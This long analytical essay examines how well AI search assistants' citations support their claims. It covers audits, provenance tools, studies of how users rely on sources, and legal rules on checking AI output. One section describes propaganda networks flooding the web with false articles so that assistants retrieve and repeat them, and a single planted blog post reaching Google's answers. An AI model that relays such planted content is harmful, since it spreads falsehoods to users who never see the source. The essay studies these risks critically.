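In early 2025, search assistants often failed to identify the right page. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes a test of eight tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The testers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search could easily trace every excerpt. Some tools invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites, and paid chatbots gave more answers that were confident but wrong than free ones did. Companies have since replaced these versions, and later tests cover the harder problem of whether the page supports what the assistant wrote.

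The best-known recent figure is that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support from the pages it cites. Petrova (2026) reported it in November in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, drawing on *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers entered 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States in March and April 2026. Google returned an Overview for 14% of all the searches and for 65% of those worded as questions, like the tenant's.

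A language model, Grok 4.1, split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of every page its Overview cited.

| Verdict | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Pages that disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
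| Omitted | No mention of the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11%. One Overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, although a page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Two people regraded 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98, and the model had been too lenient in the other two.

The true rate could still be well below 11%. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which Overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also changed before the researchers saved the pages, so some accurate claims looked unsupported.

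However, a claim passed if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it, so someone who opened only the link beside the claim would probably find support less often. Half of the searches were about sport, so the average is also a weak guide to legal questions.

Unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same Overviews. An Overview made about 13 claims on average, so if unsupported claims occurred independently, about 22% of Overviews would have none. But 42% had none, though short Overviews may account for some of the difference.

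Medical questions gave much worse results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. When an Overview cited a page that the researchers could read, a classifier judged that the page supported the statement only 47% of the time. The classifier was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Of all the statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

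Several differences could explain the gap between 89% and 57%. The health questions averaged 44 words and were harder than most trending searches, and the two teams used different software to judge support. Agnoli and colleagues also compared each statement with the pages cited for it, instead of accepting support from any page in the Overview, which is closer to what a reader does when she opens a link. The subject alone doesn't explain the gap, because health was the best-supported category in the earlier study, at 95%, although that figure comes from only 74 Overviews.

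The health study also used GPT-4.1 to mark each Overview against the physicians' criteria. Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those without earned 40.4%. An Overview's score was also unrelated to how much of it the cited pages supported.

One possible explanation is that the model answers mostly from memory and then finds pages that resemble the answer. The cited pages may also be out of date. Classifier errors would also hide a modest relationship, and a weak one did appear among the shorter questions. Even so, a patient couldn't have used the presence of links to tell a good answer from a bad one. Links were also missing most often where a poor answer could do the most harm, in 18% of Overviews on high-risk questions compared with 6% on low-risk ones.

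A newer model doesn't necessarily cite better. The technology news site TechSpot describes another test, in which Overviews didn't match their links in 37% of searches with Google's Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. Some accurate Overviews cited inaccurate pages, and some false ones linked to a page with the right answer.

Invented references still turn up in research papers, but they are easier to catch than real references that don't support the claim, because software can check whether a paper exists.

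### Pages written for AI systems to cite

None of these tests assesses the cited page itself. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, also examined who had published it. They asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health, climate change and Russia's war in Ukraine. They worded each claim in several ways, some as if a fact-checker were asking and others as if the user already believed the claim.

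| Assistant | Statements with support from any cited page | Statements with support from a credible publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 81% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 85% | 75% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen Chat | 74% | 72% |

The gap between the columns comes mostly from publishers that the researchers' database hadn't rated, because support from publishers known to be unreliable was rare, at about 1%. But when Qwen Chat cited an unreliable page, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer rested on such pages. About one ChatGPT conversation in seven cited at least one disinformation site, though the assistant wasn't always relying on the site, since it may cite a page to show where a rumour began.

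The four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources in answers about the war in Ukraine, and roughly three-quarters had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. Vykopal and colleagues point to earlier research on networks that flood the web with false articles so that AI systems will retrieve them. The articles need few human readers because an assistant can repeat their claims to people who would never have visited the sites.

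Businesses have a milder version of the same incentive. For "GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" (2024), Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages in different ways and measured how prominently AI answers used them. Adding quotations, statistics and references made a page up to about 40% more visible, while stuffing it with keywords, an old trick for climbing search rankings, did little. Quotations and references are usually signs of careful writing, but publishers can also add them to careless pages.

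One false page can be enough to put a false claim in an AI answer. TechSpot reports that a BBC journalist published false information in a blog post and later found it in Google's answers. An audit of citation support would pass such an answer, because the cited page does contain the claim. A letting agency that wanted tenants to leave quickly could do the same by publishing a page with false notice periods.

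### What a record of origin can prove

The simplest way to make citations more reliable is to show the source's exact words. Software can keep invented quotations from reaching the reader by rejecting any that don't match the source word for word. Jacob Menick and colleagues at DeepMind built a model that could quote its sources only verbatim, described in "Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes" (2022). Human raters judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. The remaining answers also came with genuine quotations, so a genuine quotation does not guarantee that an answer is plausible and supported.

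Quoting the guidance beside claim 4 would probably have helped. The tenant could have noticed that the assistant had applied a rule about two reasons for eviction to all reasons.

Some companies have built quotation into their developer interfaces, as Anthropic did in January 2025 with a feature called Citations. A developer supplies documents, the software divides them into sentences, and the model marks which sentences each part of its answer relies on. The software then copies the passage and records its position in the document. Because the model doesn't write out the quotation, Anthropic can guarantee that every citation points to a real passage in a supplied document. Endex, a customer that makes financial research software, reported that invented sources and formatting errors fell from 10% to zero. But the guarantee doesn't cover whether the passage implies the sentence that cites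 it, or whether the document is current. The passage also may not have shaped the answer, as Khan and Bhuyan's experiment with the Batman cartoon showed for a smaller model.

A more ambitious design maps claims to evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for researchers who question a chatbot about scientific papers. A language model first lists each paper's claims and the evidence for them, paragraph by paragraph. When the chatbot answers a question, the software splits the answer into claims and matches them with those in the papers. It then shows which claims in the answer have no match and which relevant claims in the papers the answer left out.

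Showing omissions is an advantage, because checking an answer's own claims can't reveal what is missing. A similar map of GOV.UK's guidance could have shown that the assistant's answer left out the limit for tenants in arrears. But the map's reliability depends on how good its matching is. The extraction method found 88% of the claims in one collection, which people had marked in scientific text, and 62% in another, which a model had marked.

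Many numbers in AI answers come from a calculation rather than a document, so there is no passage to quote. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to link such a number to the steps that produced it. In its example, a chatbot analyses visits to an online shop and reports that 31.3% of users abandon their baskets. When the reader points at the number, a panel shows that the software selected visits from mobile phones in South Africa, found that 67.3% put something in a basket and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

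The panel also shows that the 31.3% is a share of all South African mobile visits, which the sentence left unclear. As a share of the visits in which someone had filled a basket, it would be about 47%. A record like this is strong evidence because anyone with the data can repeat the calculation, but it can't show that the data are right or that the chatbot chose the calculation that answers the question.

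Researchers have also tried to trace a model's words to its training text. "OLMoTrace" (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, does this. Its tool searches more than four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for exact matches to long stretches of the model's answer. It highlights the longest and most distinctive matches in the answer and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds.

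A match proves that the same words occur in the training text, but not that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same fact from thousands of differently worded pages. The document may also be wrong. For the tenant, a match with a page from 2024 would be most useful as a warning that the model might be repeating the old law. The method needs access to the training data, which the companies behind the best-known assistants don't publish.

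Signed records of origin cover a whole document, not the individual claims in it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for them. A camera, an editing program or an AI system attaches a record to a file, stating what made the file and how it has changed since. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and the issuer signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature. If either check fails, the file or the record has changed.

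A signature shows where content came from, not whether it is true. If KPMG had signed its report on AI agents, readers could have been certain that the report was KPMG's, but its claim about UBS would still have been false. Signatures make it safer to rely on a publisher's reputation because nobody else can easily use the publisher's name. They cover only the original file, so they don't protect an assistant's paraphrase of a signed page. A missing signature proves little, since anyone can remove one.

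Nanopublications make a single assertion the unit of publishing. Paul Groth and colleagues set out the format in "The Anatomy of a Nanopublication" (2010). Each one contains a machine-readable assertion, such as "malaria – is transmitted by – mosquitoes", a record of the evidence for it, and details of who published it and when. Later versions put a hash into the web address, so nobody can change the assertion without changing its address.

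Software could compare thousands of these assertions without interpreting paragraphs. An assistant could cite one for each claim, and a publisher could issue a correction that software would find. But somebody has to write the assertions, and legal rules are hard to express in this format. An assertion that rent arrears need four weeks' notice would have to include the country, the type of tenancy and the date of the law, or it would mislead as easily as claim 4. The format records who made an assertion but doesn't test whether it is true, so a careful researcher and a propagandist can both publish valid nanopublications.

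### Whether people use the evidence

Evidence beside a claim helps only if it changes what readers believe or do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

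| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as citations should. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers. Even with sources alone, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

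One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and had given sources, people who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The experiment's links were also all real and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, so weaker links like those in the audits would probably help less.

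Which version works best depends on how accurate the assistant is. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, sources alone would produce the most correct answers with an assistant that is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that level, sources with an explanation would do better. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, people would answer 77% of questions correctly with sources and an explanation, and 71% with sources alone. Both figures are below the 95% they would get by accepting every answer, because participants rejected at least a fifth of the right answers. But the participants were used to an assistant that was wrong half the time, and might trust a more accurate one more.

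Contradictions between an answer and its explanation helped people catch errors. Three of Theta's wrong answers had such contradictions. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

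Law and colleagues went further by pointing out the contradiction. In their second experiment, 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten statements about an online shop, four of which were wrong. One group saw only the statements, another also saw the code behind them, and a third saw a panel with the steps of the calculation. When a statement was wrong, the panel marked the conflict in red. Ratings ran from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

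| | Statements alone | With code | With linked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The linked steps greatly reduced belief in wrong statements. Code helped too, but some participants saw that the statements roughly matched the output and missed the errors. In the first experiment, where all the statements were correct, linked steps and code raised ratings by about the same amount.

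The red marks probably explain much of this result. The researchers had planted the errors, so they could mark every one without false alarms. A real checker would miss some errors, and the experiment doesn't show how people would rate a wrong statement with a neat panel and no warning. They might well trust it as much as a correct one.

Participants who saw the marked errors also rated the chatbot less reliable overall than those who saw code (0.77 against 1.80, on the same kind of scale). A provider that shows users its mistakes may therefore have a worse reputation than a rival that makes just as many but leaves them hard to find.

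PaperTrail had a weaker effect. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers to edit two AI-written texts of about 300 words, based on four papers about missions to Mars. For one text they could question a chatbot that linked its answers to passages in the papers, and for the other they used PaperTrail's claim map. They trusted the language model less after using the map, rating their trust at an average of 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 after using the chatbot.

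But they edited no more with the map than without it. The researchers measured reliance as the similarity between the original and edited texts, where 1 means no change. It was 0.75 with the map and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also found the map harder to use, and several complained about slow responses. More than half mentioned lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

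The result is weaker evidence against claim maps than it first appears. Under this measure, someone who checks a sentence, finds it correct and leaves it alone counts as fully reliant. The researchers hadn't planted errors in the texts, so they couldn't count how many each group corrected. The map also covered the chatbot's answers rather than the text participants had to edit, so to use the evidence they had to ask a question, study the map and work out which sentence of the draft it affected.

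In the designs that worked best, people didn't have to do that. Law and colleagues put the steps next to the statement, with no click required, and marked the exact point of conflict. Theta's self-contradictory explanations had the conflict in the text people were already reading. Ordinary links took more effort and helped most when people opened them.

The experiments also differed in how hard it was to act on a doubt. Someone who disbelieved Theta only had to choose the other answer. Law and colleagues only asked participants for a rating, so they never had to act on an error. A NASA researcher who distrusted a sentence had to find out what was true and rewrite it under a time limit. Lower trust may reduce mistakes only when the evidence also shows what the correct answer is.

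For claim 4, a design like this would show the sentence about rent arrears beside the claim, with the conflict marked. The tenant would learn that the claim was wrong and that she might have only four weeks. But the software would first have to find that sentence. If it found only the 12-month rule, the panel would seem to confirm the mistake.

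## Who should check, and how much?

Even a well-designed panel of evidence takes time to read, and nobody can check every claim. Users have to decide which claims are worth checking, and courts, journals and public bodies have to decide who is responsible for checking.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* the chance that the check reveals the error, *L* the loss from acting on the wrong claim, and *C* the cost of the check in money or time. The rule is to check when

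*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose 2% of an assistant's claims are wrong, and a check costs $10 and finds 80% of errors. If acting on a false claim would cost $5,000, the check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80, eight times its cost. If the loss would be only $100, the check is worth $1.60, so it makes sense to skip it. The check pays for itself when the loss exceeds $625.

A false claim causes a loss only if it changes what somebody does. If the tenant has found another flat and is moving next week, being wrong about claim 4 does her no harm. If she plans to stay because of the claim, she could lose her home, so she has good reason to spend a few minutes reading the GOV.UK page.

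The rule uses the provider's reputation to estimate *p*. The table shows how that estimate changes the point at which the same $10 check becomes worthwhile.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Loss above which the check is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,500 |
| 2% | $625 |
| 10% | $125 |
| 32% | $39 |

A good record is therefore a reason to check fewer claims, but not to skip a cheap check when thousands of dollars are at stake. The estimate of *p* should also fit the question. The last row uses the invented error rate for obscure questions, which may suit claim 4 better than the assistant's average. Someone who estimates *p* from a provider's fame may set it too low and check too little.

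The rule also works for comparing checks. Asking the assistant whether it is sure costs almost nothing, but it may catch few errors. Suppose it catches 30% of them and never rejects a true claim. A claim that passes then has a 1.4% chance of being wrong, so with $5,000 at stake the $10 check is still worth about $56.

The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms and the harm that errors do to other people. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and each false alarm takes $20 of work to resolve, false alarms add about $1 to the cost of every check. As for harm to others, a lawyer might count only the fine she risks, and not the time her opponents will spend looking for invented cases. People who don't bear the whole loss will check less than they should, which is the main argument for a legal duty to check.

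### How samples earn a reputation

An organisation that receives thousands of AI answers can estimate their error rate by checking a random sample of claims. If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3% and 100 claims, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if 100 checks find no errors, the organisation can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3%.

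If a check of *n* randomly chosen claims finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 claims without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error among 300 claims raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures hold only if the organisation chooses claims at random, and preferably only one from each answer, because errors in the same answer often occur together. If the check finds only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 100 shows only that the error rate is below about 3.7%. The result applies only to the model version and the mix of questions in the sample, so a charity that wants to know the error rate for rent arrears needs to check 300 claims about rent arrears.

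The advice charity with 10,000 conversations a year and five claims in each would pay $500,000 to check every claim at $10. Checking a sample of 300 would cost $3,000. But sampling doesn't correct the claims outside the sample. Even an error rate just under 1% would leave nearly 500 false claims a year. The charity can use the result to decide what else to check, such as every notice period that a tenant is about to act on.

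Factories have long had a routine for deciding how much to check, which Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories described in "A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production" (1943). Inspectors examine every item until a set number in a row have no defects. They then examine only a random fraction until they find a defect, when they go back to examining every item.

An organisation could treat AI claims the same way, checking every claim until 100 in a row are right and then one in ten at random. By Dodge's formulas, it would end up checking about 15% of claims if the assistant were wrong 0.5% of the time, and 46% at an error rate of 2%. At 10%, it would check nearly every claim, because the assistant would almost never get 100 in a row right. These figures assume that errors are independent and that checks find all of them. The organisation should restart the count whenever the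 provider changes the model.

Under this plan, an assistant earns lighter checking through its results, and the remaining checks keep its record up to date.

### Who pays to keep the record current?

Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant, and a sample of 300 checks would cost $3,000 and help each of them choose more wisely, a benefit worth $2 per person. The sample is worth $20,000 to them in total, but nobody will spend $3,000 to gain $2. Each would rather use a record that somebody else has paid for, which economists call the free-rider problem.

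Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a similar problem in financial markets in "On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets" (1980). Traders can pay to research a company, or they can look at its share price for free and learn some of what the researchers know. If the price reflected everything the researchers knew, nobody would gain by paying for research, and without research the price would have no information to reflect. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices must leave researchers enough of an advantage to cover their costs.

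In the same way, if everyone relies on an assistant's record, nobody has a reason to update it, and it soon describes a model the provider has replaced. Under the decision rule, a $10 check that finds 80% of errors is worthwhile for someone with $100 at stake only when the error rate reaches 12.5%. The rate could therefore rise from 2% to 12% without giving that person a reason to check. Someone with $5,000 at stake has a reason to check at any rate above 0.25%, so people with a lot to lose will do most of the checking.

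Those people's checks don't automatically help anyone else. A trader's research affects the share price when she buys or sells, but a lawyer who finds a false citation in an AI draft just deletes it. Other users learn about the mistake only if someone collects and publishes such findings, as Charlotin does for court cases. Charities can fund tests of the assistants, as Full Fact has begun to do. Providers could easily pay for tests too, but they have a stake in the results.

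### What courts require of lawyers

Lawyers have the most developed duties to check AI answers. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association allows them to use generative AI but expects them to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. According to the opinion, a tool designed for legal work, or a limited task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's earlier experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. A tool's reputation with its user can therefore replace some of the checking.

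Mississippi's bar has adopted the same wording. National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI* (2026) calls that wording wrong, mainly because the tools change constantly, so last week's experience may not predict today's reliability. The article also points out that the opinion itself cites the test that found frequent hallucinations in publishers' legal tools.

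The decision rule partly supports the opinion, since a lower error rate does justify less checking. But suppose looking up a case costs $10 and always reveals an invented one, and filing an invented case costs the lawyer $5,000, as it did the lawyers in *Mata*. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance that a case is invented exceeds 0.2%. To show that the rate is lower than that, a lawyer would need to check about 1,500 randomly chosen cases from the tool's current version and find none invented. Very few lawyers can have such a record, so the opinion's allowance makes sense for generating ideas but not for citations in a court filing.

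The opinion also gives an example of sampling. A lawyer who must summarise many contracts may test the AI tool on some of them first and, if the summaries are accurate, may not need to review them all by hand. National Law Review replies that the test should be recent and use the same tool and the same kind of documents, and that the lawyer should consider the consequences of missing a provision. The size of the test also matters, because a tool that summarises 100 randomly chosen contracts without a mistake could still make mistakes in about 60 out of 2,000.

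Courts' 2026 rules leave lawyers less discretion. Since 1 June, lawyers in New York who use AI have had to review their papers and independently ensure that the papers contain no invented material (New York Unified Court System, *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System*, 2026). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing in Florida has vouched that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (Supreme Court of Florida, *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, 2026).

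Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Denver, will require filers to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by imposing financial penalties, refusing to consider the affected argument, or dismissing the appeal.

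These rules require the person who signs to check the work, and the AI tool's reputation is no excuse. The rules differ in their details, though. Verifying quotations, as the Tenth Circuit requires, would have caught the false ones in *Farris*. Florida's wording clearly covers invented cases but less clearly covers real cases that a lawyer has described misleadingly. Lawyers' older duty not to mislead the court still applies to those descriptions.

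Courts disagree more about whether filers must say that they used AI. Florida's Supreme Court has forbidden lower courts to set their own disclosure requirements, because different local rules had created a "patchwork" of obligations. New York doesn't require disclosure either, though individual judges there can add their own rules. But one federal district judge in Colorado does. The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires every filing to state whether generative AI helped to draft it. Florida's approach seems better for citations, since an invented case does the same harm whether a person or an AI invented it. A disclosure helps only if the judge or the other side then checks the filing more closely.

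According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England, made a proposal in February 2026 that would exempt statements of case and written arguments from any declaration about AI, as long as they named the legal representative who took professional responsibility for them. A lawyer's name gives judges a better reason for trust than a software brand does, because a regulator can discipline the lawyer.

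The council treats evidence differently. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that in October the council recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. A court wants a witness's own recollection, which it can't check in a law library.

Some rules also apply to people without lawyers. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut judges can end the case of anyone, represented or not, who fails to verify AI-generated citations and evidence. A tenant defending herself there has the same duty to check as a large law firm, although she may never have looked up a case before.

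### When the AI's answer is the evidence

A harder problem arises when someone offers an AI system's output as proof of a fact, such as that two photographs show the same person. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule covers an expert who uses AI, but it doesn't clearly cover a witness who ran the program without knowing how it works. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin observes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

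A proposed Rule 707 would have applied the expert standard to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. After a public consultation, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to recommend it for now, and redrafted it. Under the new draft, whoever offers the AI evidence must show that it meets the expert standard, notify the other side, and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof.

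People who commented on the proposal disagreed about whether a track record could replace the expert. Some thought courts should always require an expert. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable, or that future AI might be "self-validating". Validation tests would be a form of independent audit, and much better evidence than a provider's reputation. But they measure average accuracy, and the draft also requires the method to be applied reliably to the facts of the case. An expert can say, for example, whether a particular photograph was too blurred for the program.

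The rule's prospects are poor. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June the committee that oversees federal court rules sent the rule back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

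Ontario is moving faster than the United States. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text in November. For now, US judges must use the existing rules. Bellin thinks these are mostly adequate and would use the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand statements, to fill the gap. The US advisory committee doubts that hearsay law applies, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

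### Journals and public buyers

Scientific journals mostly rely on authors to check AI output. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, holds authors responsible for any text that AI helped them write. It doesn't allow an AI system to be an author, because a system can't be responsible for the work's accuracy. It also doesn't allow authors to cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

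Many publishers also use software that compares references with databases such as Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, but invented references still get through.

In January 2026 GPTZero reported finding about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The organisers replied that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate the research. That is reasonable, but acceptance by a respected conference still doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked up the references. The conference could run a similar scan itself before accepting papers.

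Governments that buy AI systems have tended to ask providers for documents. A U.S. executive order from July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under guidance from December 2025, agencies must at least ask vendors for material such as an acceptable-use policy, a description of the model, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that collects only this material relies largely on the provider's own account, and has a better basis for trust if it also tests the model on its own questions.

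The European Union's model contract clauses for public buyers allow for more independent evidence. The version for high-risk systems lets the buyer and supplier agree on accuracy levels, and lets the buyer have an auditor check that the supplier complies. Public bodies don't have to use the clauses, and how much an audit reveals depends on the questions it samples.

Buyers also need rules for suppliers who use AI in their work but don't sell it. The Australian department that hired Deloitte was buying a report, and a test of Deloitte's AI tools would not have shown that staff had skipped the final check of the references. A contract could require the supplier to look up every reference and let the buyer check a random sample before paying. If ten of a report's 150 references were false, checking a random 30 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

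### Providers' terms and liability

AI companies use their terms of service to make users responsible for checking. OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", and to evaluate its accuracy before using or sharing it. Anthropic's consumer terms similarly tell people not to rely on output without independently confirming its accuracy. A provider can benefit from a reputation for accuracy while disclaiming any promise of it in its contract.

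Courts don't always accept that users should have checked. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. As with claim 4, the linked page contradicted the answer. It said the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the man about C$812 including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. The ruling protects people who rely on a company's name when the company is describing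 its own rules, but it doesn't bind other courts.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia reached the opposite result in a different kind of case. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false claim that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users about errors and partly because the journalist had quickly established that the story was untrue and never published it.

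The two cases don't conflict, because they concern different legal wrongs and different victims. Disclaimers also failed to protect xAI in September 2025, when a Hamburg court issued an interim order against it after its chatbot Grok made a false statement about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. This test is also useful for AI answers. If 1,000 customers ask an airline's chatbot the same question and checking the answer costs $10, the airline can check it once for $10, while the customers would spend $10,000 checking it separately. The argument is weaker for a general assistant, because its provider can't foresee every question or know what each user will do with the answer. But the provider can foresee that many English tenants will ask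 about notice periods, and it could check those answers whenever the law changes.

### Can people afford to check, and can they do it well?

Checking may take more time than the AI saves. Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar, argues in "The Verification-Value Paradox" (2025) that the more lawyers use AI to save time, the more they must verify by hand, so the net benefit is often negligible. If an assistant saves a lawyer an hour on a memo with 20 citations, and each citation takes five minutes to check, she loses 40 minutes overall.

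That comparison is fair only if a lawyer working without AI could skip reading the cases, which a careful lawyer wouldn't do. Checking is also often quicker than searching, because the assistant has already suggested where to look. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest where checking means doing the whole job again. For instance, somebody has to read the whole contract to be sure that a summary of it has left nothing out.

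A person can weigh this before using AI at all. It is worthwhile if the saving exceeds the cost of checking plus the expected loss from errors that the check misses:

saving > *C* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

Suppose a draft saves $100 of work and costs $40 to check, the check finds 80% of serious errors, and a missed error costs $5,000. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, checking and missed errors together cost an average of $60 per draft, so the draft is worth using. If 10% do, the average cost is $140, which is more than the draft saves. The assistant's track record therefore matters even to someone who checks every draft.

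Another objection is that only experts can check properly. People without legal training can confirm that a case exists, but they may not notice that a later decision overruled it. In the formula, an expert has a higher *d* but usually also a higher *C*.

Suppose an expert's check costs $50 and finds 95% of errors, while a layperson's costs $5 and finds 30%. If 2% of answers are wrong and a missed error would cost $5,000, the expert's check saves an average of $45 after its cost, and the layperson's saves $25. If a missed error would cost only $1,000, the layperson's check saves $1 and the expert's loses $31. People should therefore check what they can themselves on everyday matters, and pay for an expert when they have a lot to lose.

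Those who most need an expert are often least able to pay for one, and professional training doesn't guarantee a careful check. Most of the lawyers whom courts have fined for citing nonexistent cases could easily have caught the error. Laypeople can check claims more easily when the evidence is written for them. The tenant can see from GOV.UK's guidance that claim 4 is wrong, although she may need help to work out what kind of tenancy she has.

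She can get that help from a housing charity such as Shelter without paying a lawyer. If the charity's advisers recorded the AI mistakes tenants brought to them and published the results, they would also help people who never call.
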